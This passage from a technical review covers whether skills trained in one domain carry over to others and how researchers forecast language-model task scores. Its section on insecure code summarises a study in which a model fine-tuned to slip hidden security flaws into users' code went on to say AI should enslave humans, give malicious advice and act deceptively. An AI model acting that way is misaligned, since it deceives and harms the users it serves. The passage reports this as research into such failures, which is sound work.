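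Mixing the categories also prevented the losses. A copy trained on a mixture of 100,000 examples, as many as each specialist was trained on, improved in every category. Imitation was also less harmful with a broad mixture. Fine-tuning on the answers to all 600,000 examples barely changed the 7-billion-weight model's overall average, from 52.4 to 52.8, while reinforcement learning raised it to 57.2. Breadth of data may therefore protect a model's other skills even when the training is not on-policy. However, these examples contained answers without reasoning, so they are not directly comparable with the mathematics solutions.

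*TRON* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic account. The team wrote 520 programs that generate picture puzzles and check the answers, then trained copies of a model with 4 billion weights, each on one type of puzzle. The copy trained on mathematics puzzles solved 56.7% of mazes, up from 36.7% before training. The copy trained on spatial puzzles, which included finding paths, solved 53.3%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 30 mazes, in which case the mathematics copy solved six more than before training and one more than the spatial copy.

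The researchers conclude that transfer depends on the underlying ability a task requires, not on what the picture looks like. Mathematics and mazes look different, but both take many steps of reasoning. On MathVerse, a test of visual mathematics problems, the copy trained on mathematics scored 41.2%, slightly below the original model's 43.2%, while a copy trained on charts and diagrams scored 44.7%. Many MathVerse questions give some of the information only in the figure. The researchers' explanation is that reading figures is a separate skill, which only the diagram copy had practised.

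This explanation is plausible but came after the results. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks mix several abilities and that nobody can reliably say in advance which ones a future task will need, so they recommend training on as wide a variety of puzzles as possible. The maze result was also their most dramatic example. Across all the benchmarks, the mathematics copy's average rose by 1.8 points.

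*TRON* and *Vero* both found that training on spatial tasks helped models with mathematical images, so their results conflict less than their conclusions do. *TRON* tested models only on reasoning benchmarks, which would not show whether they had become worse at writing captions. *Vero* averaged its scores over broad categories, which could hide a large gain on one kind of puzzle.

The next table collects results from all of these experiments. Changes are in points relative to the model before training, except in the HumanEval row, which compares training on hard problems with training on a full range of difficulty. The training is reinforcement learning unless noted.

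| Trained on | Tested on | Change | Weights (billions) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +10.9 | 14 | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics, by imitation | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −7.8 | 14 | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Following instructions | +0.8 | 14 | Huan and colleagues |
| Mathematics, by imitation | Following instructions | −26.9 | 14 | Huan and colleagues |
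| Invented arithmetic problems | Questions about Wikipedia | +12.2 | 0.6 | Kabra and colleagues |
| Invented arithmetic problems | Questions about Wikipedia | +7.3 | 1.7 | Kabra and colleagues |
| Hard mathematics only | Short programs (HumanEval) | −9.2 | 7 | Cheng, Hao and colleagues |
| Scientific and mathematical diagrams | Locating and counting objects | −3.3 | 7 | Sarch and colleagues |
| Spatial tasks | Scientific and mathematical diagrams | +6.6 | 8 | Sarch and colleagues |
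| Visual mathematics | Mazes | +20.0 | 4 | Yang and colleagues |
| Visual mathematics | MathVerse | −1.9 | 4 | Yang and colleagues |

### From small models to frontier systems

Two models are too few to support extending these figures to the largest models. The gain on questions about Wikipedia fell from 12.2 points to 7.3 as the model grew from 0.6 to 1.7 billion weights. If the gain kept falling by the same amount each time the model's size grew by the same factor, it would reach zero at about 8 billion weights, and arithmetic practice would harm anything larger. But the larger model also started with a higher score, so it had less room to improve. A credible extrapolation would need a scaling law for transfer, fitted to many models that differ only in size.

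The starting point matters as well as the size. Several of these experiments began with a base model that had not yet learned to answer questions in the expected form, so almost any training could raise its scores. A developer adding mathematics to the training of a finished commercial model would not get that gain. The added training might also do less damage to performance in other domains, because developers can train on many domains at once, and in *Vero* a mixture of domains removed the losses.

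Nearly all of these results also come from one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), which studied transfer between mathematics, code and puzzles, used Qwen2.5 models too. Random rewards helped a Qwen model but generally not models from other families, so transfer may differ between families.

Because there is so little direct evidence, people who study frontier systems disagree about how far skills carry over. Sebastian Bubeck of OpenAI expects the progress in mathematics to spread. He argues that one mistake ruins a long proof, so a system that can write such a proof must be able to find and correct its own errors. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers hope to carry this ability over to fields such as biology and materials science. Bubeck compares this to schooling, where students learn mathematics to practise logical thinking even though few will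 ever write proofs. He also says that OpenAI's training methods are general, so progress in other sciences should follow.

General methods and transferable skills are separate reasons for optimism about AI in other fields. If the training methods are general, OpenAI could improve a model at biology by training it on biology problems, even if nothing carried over from mathematics. But that would require suitable problems and a way to check the answers, which many fields lack. If the habit of correcting errors carries over from mathematics, a model could improve at biology without training on biology problems.

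There is a little evidence that this habit carries over. Sarch and colleagues examined how their specialist models reasoned on all six categories of visual task. The model trained on scientific and mathematical diagrams backtracked in 48% of its answers, compared with an average of 27%. The habit spread beyond diagrams, although this training lowered the score for locating and counting objects, where short, direct searches seemed to work better. Checking its work may help a model more in biology than in finding a camera in a photograph, but the model also has to be able to recognize a mistake in biology.

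Toby Ord argued in June 2026 that gains on checkable tasks carry over only partly to other work, whereas Anthropic describes steady gains across skills. Both could be right, because training on many skills at once could produce steady gains, just as it could produce the general factor in benchmark scores. Opus 5, which Anthropic trained without security tasks, provides better evidence about transfer, despite the problems with that comparison.

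Partial transfer can also mean very different amounts. In the experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, the transferability index was 29 or 5, depending on whether one particular test was included. If the index is 29, a developer that doubled its model's mathematics scores could expect a relative gain of 29% on other tasks, which would be well worth having. If it is 5, the developer would do much better to find a way to train on those tasks directly.

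### Insecure code and general misconduct

Training on one task can also change a model in ways that tests of skill do not measure. In the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, the model said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

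Copies fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did copies fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. Learning to write flawed code was therefore not enough to cause the misconduct. It seemed to matter that the assistant in the examples was acting against the user's interests.

A developer who tested this model only on programming would have missed the change, because researchers can measure transfer to another task only by testing that task. The effect was also inconsistent, as the trained models sometimes behaved well. Betley and colleagues ran many further experiments to narrow down the cause but left a full explanation to future work.

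## Predicting task scores from compute and from ability profiles

The experiments on transfer all measured the effect of training afterwards. A developer about to spend months on a training run would prefer to know the result beforehand. Researchers try to predict it by extrapolating from smaller or shorter runs. They also measure the abilities of finished models and use the results to predict how those models will do on tasks they have not been tested on.

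### The scaling law for text prediction

The most dependable forecasts are of a model's loss, its average error at predicting the next token. A widely used form of the scaling law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because even that model couldn't be certain of the next word in a novel. The other two terms are the error from the model being too small and the error from too little data. Researchers train many small models with different values of *N* and *D*, then choose the constants *E*, *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* that best fit the measured losses.

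This example uses invented round numbers: *E* = 1.7, *A* = 400, *B* = 1,500, and *a* and *b* both one-third. For a model with 1 billion weights and 27 billion training tokens, the cube roots are 1,000 and 3,000, so the loss is 1.7 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.6. Multiplying the weights and the tokens by eight halves the last two terms, so the loss falls to 1.7 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 2.15. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so this improvement takes 64 times as much computation. But even an infinitely large model would only reach 2.2 if it were trained on the original 27 billion tokens. A developer can use the law to decide how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text.

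In the law, *D* is the total number of training tokens, so a token from an algebra text counts the same as one from celebrity gossip. A developer who changes the mixture of text has to fit the constants again.

### From prediction error to task score

A forecast of a model's task score from computing power can go wrong at any of several steps. More computing power lowers the model's average loss. A lower average usually means a lower loss on the tokens that make up the task's answers, so the model gives the right answers a higher probability. A scoring rule then turns those probabilities into a percentage.

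The average loss can hide what happens on the tokens that matter, as it did in the earlier example of a model that learned to add. It also depends on the text used to measure it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two public collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on a collection of computer code, the C4 models seemed far better at the task than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, the same switch reversed which collection looked better. RedPajama contains much more code than C4, which probably explains some of this, since a model can be poor at predicting code and still be good at English.

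This is much less of a problem when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data had matching capabilities when their loss was equal, even if they differed in size, architecture or tokenizer. The finding is encouraging for developers who plan to enlarge a model without changing its data, but it is less helpful for explaining the gains in mathematics and security, because developers kept changing the data.

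### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and his colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Examples included three-digit subtraction, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. If such jumps are common, experiments on small models will miss many of the abilities that developers most want to know about.

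Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied in 2023 that the scoring rule produces many of the jumps. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model's errors are independent, a steady improvement on each token looks like this:

| Accuracy on each token | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
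| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

The middle column falls gradually, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the apparent jump became a smooth curve. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that marked multiple-choice answers right or wrong.

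The jumps still matter under this argument, because someone who needs the product of two numbers can't use an answer with one wrong digit. But the argument offers a way to predict a jump, by forecasting the accuracy on each token and calculating the share of entirely correct answers from it. Even that becomes hard for long answers. If a researcher forecasts that a model will get 99% of tokens right, give or take half a percentage point, the share of 200-token answers that are entirely correct could be anywhere from 5% to 37%.

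A gentler scoring rule doesn't remove every jump either. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models scored no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother measures. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes from this and later work that careful scoring reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it. Randomness in training can also produce jumps. In a 2025 study, Rosie Zhao and colleagues repeatedly trained small models on artificial tasks, using different random starting weights. Some models acquired an ability while others of the same size did not. The proportion that did rose smoothly with model size, but someone who trained only one model of each size could have seen a sudden jump.

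A steep curve can also look like a jump if it has too few points. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that early studies often had about five models spread over many orders of magnitude of computing power. When the researchers used dozens of models, four of the tasks on Wei's list followed smooth S-shaped curves. They could often predict where a curve would turn upwards using only models that scored slightly above chance.

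Part of the dispute is therefore about whether a steep but smooth rise should count as a jump. For forecasting, the more important question is whether results from the flat part of the curve can predict where the steep part begins. On some tasks they can, though researchers had to use a measure other than the main score.

### Probability that moves among wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests seem ideal for forecasting, because they are cheap and easy to mark. In 2024 Schaeffer and a larger group studied five families of models on twelve such tests and explained why the scores are so hard to predict. A model gets a question right if it gives the right option a higher probability than any of the wrong ones. Its score therefore depends on the wrong options as much as on the right one. Here is an invented question with four options:

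| | Right option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 10% | 5% | 4% | 3% | Right |
| Larger model | 20% | 25% | 5% | 2% | Wrong |

The remaining probability goes to text that isn't one of the options. The larger model gives the right option twice the probability, as a scaling law might predict, but it also raises the probability of one wrong option above that of the right one, so it gets the question wrong.

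Schaeffer's group found that the probability of the right option, taken alone, was closely related to computing power. The relationship weakened when they divided that probability by the total for all the options (which lowers it from 45% to 38% in the example), and weakened again when they scored each answer as right or wrong. A better forecast would have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes as models grow, and pretraining loss contains little information about that.

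### How often task scores follow a simple curve

Lourie and colleagues took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues and checked whether performance on each followed a simple formula based on the loss, one that becomes a straight line after a standard transformation. It did for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse as the loss improved, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern, or had no trend.

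Ten of the tasks in Gadre's experiments also appeared in a second set of experiments, and three of them showed a different pattern there. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean curve in the second set, where the questions had a different number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's experiments but not in the second set, because the models there covered too narrow a range of losses.

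The 39% figure is not a limit on the share of abilities that could ever be predicted. The models were small, so some tasks may have been too hard for any of them to show a trend. The study also counted S-shaped curves as irregular, although researchers can sometimes extrapolate them. Gadre's group had used the same experiments to argue that language models "scale reliably" on downstream tasks, but they had predicted the average error over many tasks, in which irregularities partly cancel out. Both groups can be right, but a predictable average is of little help to a developer worried about one dangerous ability.

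*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts task scores with a neural network instead of a single formula. The network learned from the records of many public training runs. It takes a model's past scores on a task and its losses on individual tokens, and predicts the model's later scores. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped scaling laws, and it also worked on model families and tasks absent from its training data. This accuracy is less impressive if the scores were barely changing, since a forecast of no change would then also do well. The method also needs the early results of a run, so a developer can't use it before training starts.

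### Forecasts that worked

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. Before the model finished training, OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power to predict how well it would do on most of HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. OpenAI reported in its 2023 technical report that the forecast was accurate.

Several choices made the forecast easier. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for one group and said the others had gone almost as well, except the easiest, where GPT-4 fell short of the prediction. It also forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself. Going from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 barely changes a percentage score, but on a logarithmic scale it is as large a step as from 10% to 100%. Results from small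 models are therefore useful even on problems those models almost never solve. OpenAI had trained the smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, so the forecast showed the effect of more computing power, not of a new method or new data.

OpenAI also described a task on which simple extrapolation would have failed. The task tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Earlier models became worse at it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

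Other forecasts predict an intermediate measure first. In 2024 Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI used a formula like the one above to predict a model's loss on the correct answers to a task from its size and training data. They then converted that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. They fitted both steps on a "ladder" of small models that took 1% of the computing power of the target models. On four multiple-choice tasks, their forecasts for models with 7 and 13 billion weights were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy. Measuring the loss on the task's own answers avoids the weakest step, but it requires a test with known answers. The small models also trained on the same mixture of text as the large ones.

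Choosing predictable tasks also improves forecasts. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* mentions a method that groups tasks by how they behave and forecasts only the predictable ones. This is sensible for comparing two model designs, but it doesn't help forecast tasks outside the predictable group.

### Curves for reinforcement learning

All of these methods predict the results of pretraining, but much of the recent progress in mathematics and code came afterwards, from reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power for this stage in o3 as in o1. They spent over 400,000 hours of processor time looking for a law that would describe it. Their curve, with some of the symbols renamed, is

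*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*R*max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*s*)

*R* is the share of attempts that succeed after training with an amount *C* of computing power. *R*₀ is the share at the start of training, *R*max is the ceiling that training approaches, *C*mid is the amount of computing power that produces half of the total gain, and *s* sets how steep the curve is.

In the largest experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 processor-hours, and results from the next 50,000 followed it closely. For a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 processor-hours and extrapolated to 45,000.

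Forecasting is easier near the top of such a curve, where the success rate changes little. Suppose *R*₀ is 30%, *R*max is 61%, *C*mid is 4,000 hours and *s* is 1. The 61% is the ceiling the researchers estimated for their best method, and the other values are invented. The success rate would be 58.7% after 50,000 hours and 59.8% after 100,000, so doubling the training adds about one point. A forecast made at 2,000 hours would be a harder test because most of the gain is still to come. The researchers had to leave out roughly the first 1,500 hours to get a stable fit.

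The curve is still useful for choosing between training methods. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings, so a developer who compared them only on short runs would have picked the wrong one. Small technical details also changed the ceiling. For example, calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%. Because the ceiling depends on how the model is trained, it isn't a fixed limit on what the model can learn, and a forecast for one method doesn't carry over to another. The formula also doesn't work for methods that become unstable as training continues.

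Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the training problems the same within each curve. They measured success on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection, so the curve mainly predicts how well the model will do on more problems like those it trains on. Scores on the 2024 AIME also rose steadily. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, adds that when the researchers trained a model on mathematics and code together, each subject followed its own S-shaped curve. Neither curve gives a score for a subject left out of training.

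According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the curve usually flattens only after far more training than most groups can afford, so most developers may never see its ceiling. Several recent studies use a simpler law, in which each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points. Both laws fitted the observed part of training almost perfectly. Forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the computing power in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier. The two laws' long-range forecasts differ because the simpler law has no ceiling and would eventually predict a success rate above 100%. A good fit to a short run doesn't show which law to trust, so a developer can't use it to judge whether ten times as much training would be worth the money.

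### Placing models in a space of a few abilities

Training dozens of models to fit a curve is expensive, so Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 existing base models from 21 families on common benchmarks. Principal-component analysis, which finds the main dimensions in a table of scores, reduced each model's scores to three numbers that accounted for about 97% of the variation. Ruan and colleagues interpreted these numbers as general ability, reasoning (mostly mathematics and code) and programming. The Epoch Capabilities Index condenses scores from many benchmarks into a single number.

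To predict the score on a new task, they fitted

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *α* + *β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃

*S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the model's three abilities, each *β* is how much the task depends on the corresponding ability, and *α* reflects how easy the task is. On a task with *α* = −4, *β*₁ = 1, *β*₂ = 0 and *β*₃ = 2, a model with a general ability (*S*₁) of 2 and a programming ability (*S*₃) of 0.5 would score 27%. Raising its programming ability to 1.5 would raise its score to 73%.

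Within one model family, each ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The line differs between families because some gain more ability from the same compute. This is why predictions from the three abilities were much more accurate than those from compute alone.

The researchers fitted their formulas to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. They also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was much larger than any model used for fitting. The predictions for the supposedly emergent tasks held up. This meets part of the standard set out at the start, since the forecasts came before the results. However, the researchers needed each new model's scores on other benchmarks, so they could not have made these predictions from a training plan alone.

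They also predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from the results of weaker models. The formula gave programming ability a large weight, which fits the idea that coding skill helps with other work. But the evidence is weak, because the test set for one benchmark contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the other contained only GPT-4. Models that are good at code may also be good agents for some other reason, such as more training of every kind.

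### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

Observational scaling laws predict a model's overall score on a test that other models have already taken. To predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly, even one from an unfamiliar test, researchers need a description of the question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system for this called ADeLe. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The accuracy figures below come from the 2025 preprint and the supplement to the *Nature* article.

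The method starts with 18 written scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that makes no such demand, to 5 or more. The levels are meant to reflect how rare the ability is among people. At level 3, a group of 1,000 people should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who can answer. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and human raters checked a sample. Each question also has a rating for how hard its answer is to guess.

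A model that attempts all the questions gets an ability profile. Its ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand on that scale. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

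The researchers made the study's main predictions with random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, rather than by comparing the two profiles directly. They trained one forest for each of 15 models to estimate the model's chance of success on a question from the question's ratings. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the forest gives a randomly chosen question the model got right a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

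| Forecast based on | Questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All demand ratings, average over 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| All demand ratings, GPT-4o only | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| All demand ratings, OpenAI o1 only | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Only unusualness, amount of work and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

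The averages give more weight to stronger models. On familiar tasks, the ratings predict success no better than a language model trained to do so from the question's text. Their advantage appears on new tasks and grows on new benchmarks, where a forecast is most useful. The predicted probabilities are also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

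Accuracy fell most for reasoning models such as o1, which are the closest of the 15 to current systems. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because their collection has too few very hard questions. o1 answered 84% of the collection's questions correctly, which left relatively few failures to learn from. The problem would be worse for the models of late 2026, and the researchers plan to extend the scales beyond level 5.

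The last row of the table suggests that a good part of the predictive power has little to do with reasoning or knowledge. A forecast can be fairly accurate if it is based on whether a question is multiple-choice, how familiar it is and how long it is. When Zhou and colleagues used a fixed formula to compare a model's abilities with a question's demands, instead of a trained predictor, the average AUROC was 0.76 at best. The profiles therefore contain useful information, but much of the accuracy comes from the trained predictor.

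The ADeLe Team gives a higher figure in a summary for Microsoft, which says the method predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks with about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This may be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct forecasts. The difference matters because always predicting success for o1 would be right 84% of the time on these questions without distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

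### Predicting the effect of new training data

A developer could use an ability profile to decide which of its models to use for a task, or observational scaling laws to estimate a model's score on an expensive test from its results on cheaper ones. Both methods require a model that has already been trained and tested. An ability profile can show that a model would answer more legal questions correctly if its logical reasoning rose by one level, but it can't show what training would produce that rise.

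Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not translate directly to decisions about pretraining. Each family of similarly trained models has its own straight line relating computing power to ability, and a new mixture of training text creates a new family whose line nobody has measured. Their results show that data can change the line. Models trained mainly on code, and the Phi models, which were trained on text written by other models, began to benefit from step-by-step reasoning at a smaller scale than other families but then improved more slowly.

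Small experiments can help a developer choose between collections of training text. In 2025 Ian Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 such collections. When they compared two collections using models with 150 million weights, the collection that did better also did better at 1 billion weights about 80% of the time. That is much better than guessing, but the increase in size is modest, and the comparison predicts only which collection will do better, not its score.

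Jiasheng Ye and colleagues went further in 2024 with a formula for mixtures they had not tried:

*L*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ × e^(*t*ᵢ₁*r*₁ + *t*ᵢ₂*r*₂ + …)

*L*ᵢ is the loss on one kind of text, such as mathematics. Each *r* is the share of the training data that comes from one source, and each *t* is how much that source raises or lowers the loss. For example, if the *t* for code's effect on mathematics is negative, adding code makes the model better at predicting mathematical text. The *t* values therefore measure transfer. The researchers used the formula to choose a mixture for a model with 1 billion weights. That model did as well as one trained for 48% longer on the standard mixture.

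Of these methods, this one comes closest to predicting the effect of new data, but it requires training small models on several mixtures first to estimate each *t*. It also predicts loss, so forecasting test scores would still require the unreliable steps from loss to score. The effects of post-training are even harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites a law that predicts the result of fine-tuning from the amount of data, but only for the task the model is fine-tuned on. To predict how reinforcement learning on mathematics will change a model's legal analysis, a developer would need something like Ye's *t* for that pair of subjects and evidence of whether it stays the same as the model grows.

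## Theories of how skills emerge from data

The formulas for predicting scores and mixtures contain constants that researchers have to measure, such as the *t* for code's effect on mathematics. A theory of how models acquire skills would explain where these constants come from, so that a developer could calculate them from a description of the training data. Researchers have attempted at least five such theories. The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview suggests testing each one by asking whether it could have predicted how good a model would be at security from a full description of the model's coding data.

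### Learning skills in order of use

A model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, yet some of its abilities seem to appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains this by treating text prediction as a very large number of small skills, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. One quantum might be continuing a sequence of numbers, and another recalling a particular fact.

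The theory assumes that models learn the most frequently used skills first, and that frequency of use follows a power law. If we rank the skills from most to least used, the share of predictions that the *k*-th skill helps with is

*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^−(*a*+1)

where *a* is a positive constant. Suppose also that lacking a skill costs the model the same extra loss each time the skill would have helped. A model that has learned the first *n* skills then has a remaining error proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

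remaining error ∝ (*n*+1)^−(*a*+1) + (*n*+2)^−(*a*+1) + … ≈ *n*^−*a* / *a*

The last step approximates the sum by the area under the curve *x*^−(*a*+1) beyond *n*, so the remaining error is proportional to *n*^−*a*. If *a* is 1, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The terms beyond the tenth skill add up to 0.095 and those beyond the hundredth to 0.00995, so learning ten times as many skills leaves about a tenth of the error.

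If every skill takes up the same number of weights, a model with ten times as many weights can learn ten times as many skills, and its remaining error falls as *N*^−*a*. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, the rarest skill it can learn from *D* examples has a frequency proportional to 1/*D*. The number of skills then grows more slowly with data than with weights, as *D*^(1/(*a*+1)), and the error falls as *D*^−(*a*/(*a*+1)). Researchers can test the theory by comparing these exponents with measured ones.

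Michaud and colleagues first tested it on artificial data containing 500 puzzles, some much more common than others. In each puzzle, a small network received 100 ones and zeros and had to classify the number of ones in three particular positions as odd or even. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, while their average error fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built both the separate skills and the power law into the data.

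The evidence from real language models is weaker. The loss of the Pythia models fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083, once the researchers left out the largest model, which did not fit the trend. At that exponent, a model has to learn ten times as many skills to remove 17% of its remaining error. If the theory is right, the frequencies of the skills should fall as *k*^−1.083. To check this, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by how similarly they would change the model's weights in training. The group sizes fell as about *k*^−1.24.

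Michaud and colleagues count this as agreement because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But an uncertainty of even 0.2 allows *a* to be anything from 0.04 to 0.44. Learning ten times as many skills could then remove anywhere from 9% to 64% of the remaining error, so this was an easy test to pass. They also found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than at one. Their theory can explain this if most tokens draw on several skills, though they acknowledge that a smooth process without separate skills might be a simpler explanation.

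*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how fast loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training time. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another and the scaling exponents for model size and training time are equal. This seems closer to published results. Both models have trouble if the *k*-th most common skill has a frequency of exactly 1/*k*, because they then predict that making a network larger would not help.

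*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model treats skills as independent, when one skill may depend on another. As evidence that the order matters, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites training snapshots in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combined them. The original theory also makes the simplifying assumption that either weights or data limit the number of skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lets both limit it together, which explains why a larger model helps less when there is little new text to train it on.

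Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. Applying this to cybersecurity would require estimating how often predicting code involves, for example, working out where a program stores a value in memory. Their grouping method can't provide that estimate in advance, because it identifies skills from what a trained model already predicts well.

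### Combinations of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) use a diagram with skills on one side and short texts on the other. Lines connect each text to every skill a reader needs to understand it, and the theory doesn't require listing the skills. One of their examples is a well-known test sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Working out who "they" are takes some grammar, an understanding of what "because" implies, and knowledge of councilmen and demonstrators.

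A person has no doubt about who feared violence, but a model that gives each group a 50% chance has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on that question. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's avoidable loss, the part above the scaling law's *E*, closely tracks its mistakes on such questions. In the version of the law they use, avoidable loss roughly halves each time both the model and its data grow tenfold.

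Arora and Goyal define competence at a skill as the model's success rate on texts that need it. But a model that misunderstands only 10% of texts might misunderstand every text that needs one particular skill. They deal with this by assuming that each text needs a random set of skills. The model's mistakes then can't be concentrated on a large share of the skills, because the texts that need those skills are too widely scattered.

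Arora and Goyal's basic theorem limits how often a model can fail on texts that need a given skill, for most skills. Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of texts and each text needs eight skills. Then, for at least 80% of skills, the model misunderstands no more than about 31% of the texts that need the skill. This limit is 40% if each text needs four skills and 24% if it needs sixteen. The theory predicts that models learn skills better from complex text, provided loss falls equally fast on simple and complex text. Arora and Goyal knew of no study that had tested this.

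The same argument covers combinations of skills. If we join the texts in pairs, each pair is about twice as likely as a single text to contain a mistake. Halving the avoidable loss cancels this out, so the theory's guarantee for single skills then holds for pairs. A tenfold increase in scale is therefore enough to extend the guarantee to pairs, a hundredfold increase to groups of four, and a thousandfold increase to groups of eight.

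In their illustration, there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is competent at most of them individually. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be competent at most groups of eight. There are about 10³² ways to pick eight skills in order, far more than the training text could contain, so the model would have to handle combinations that never appeared there.

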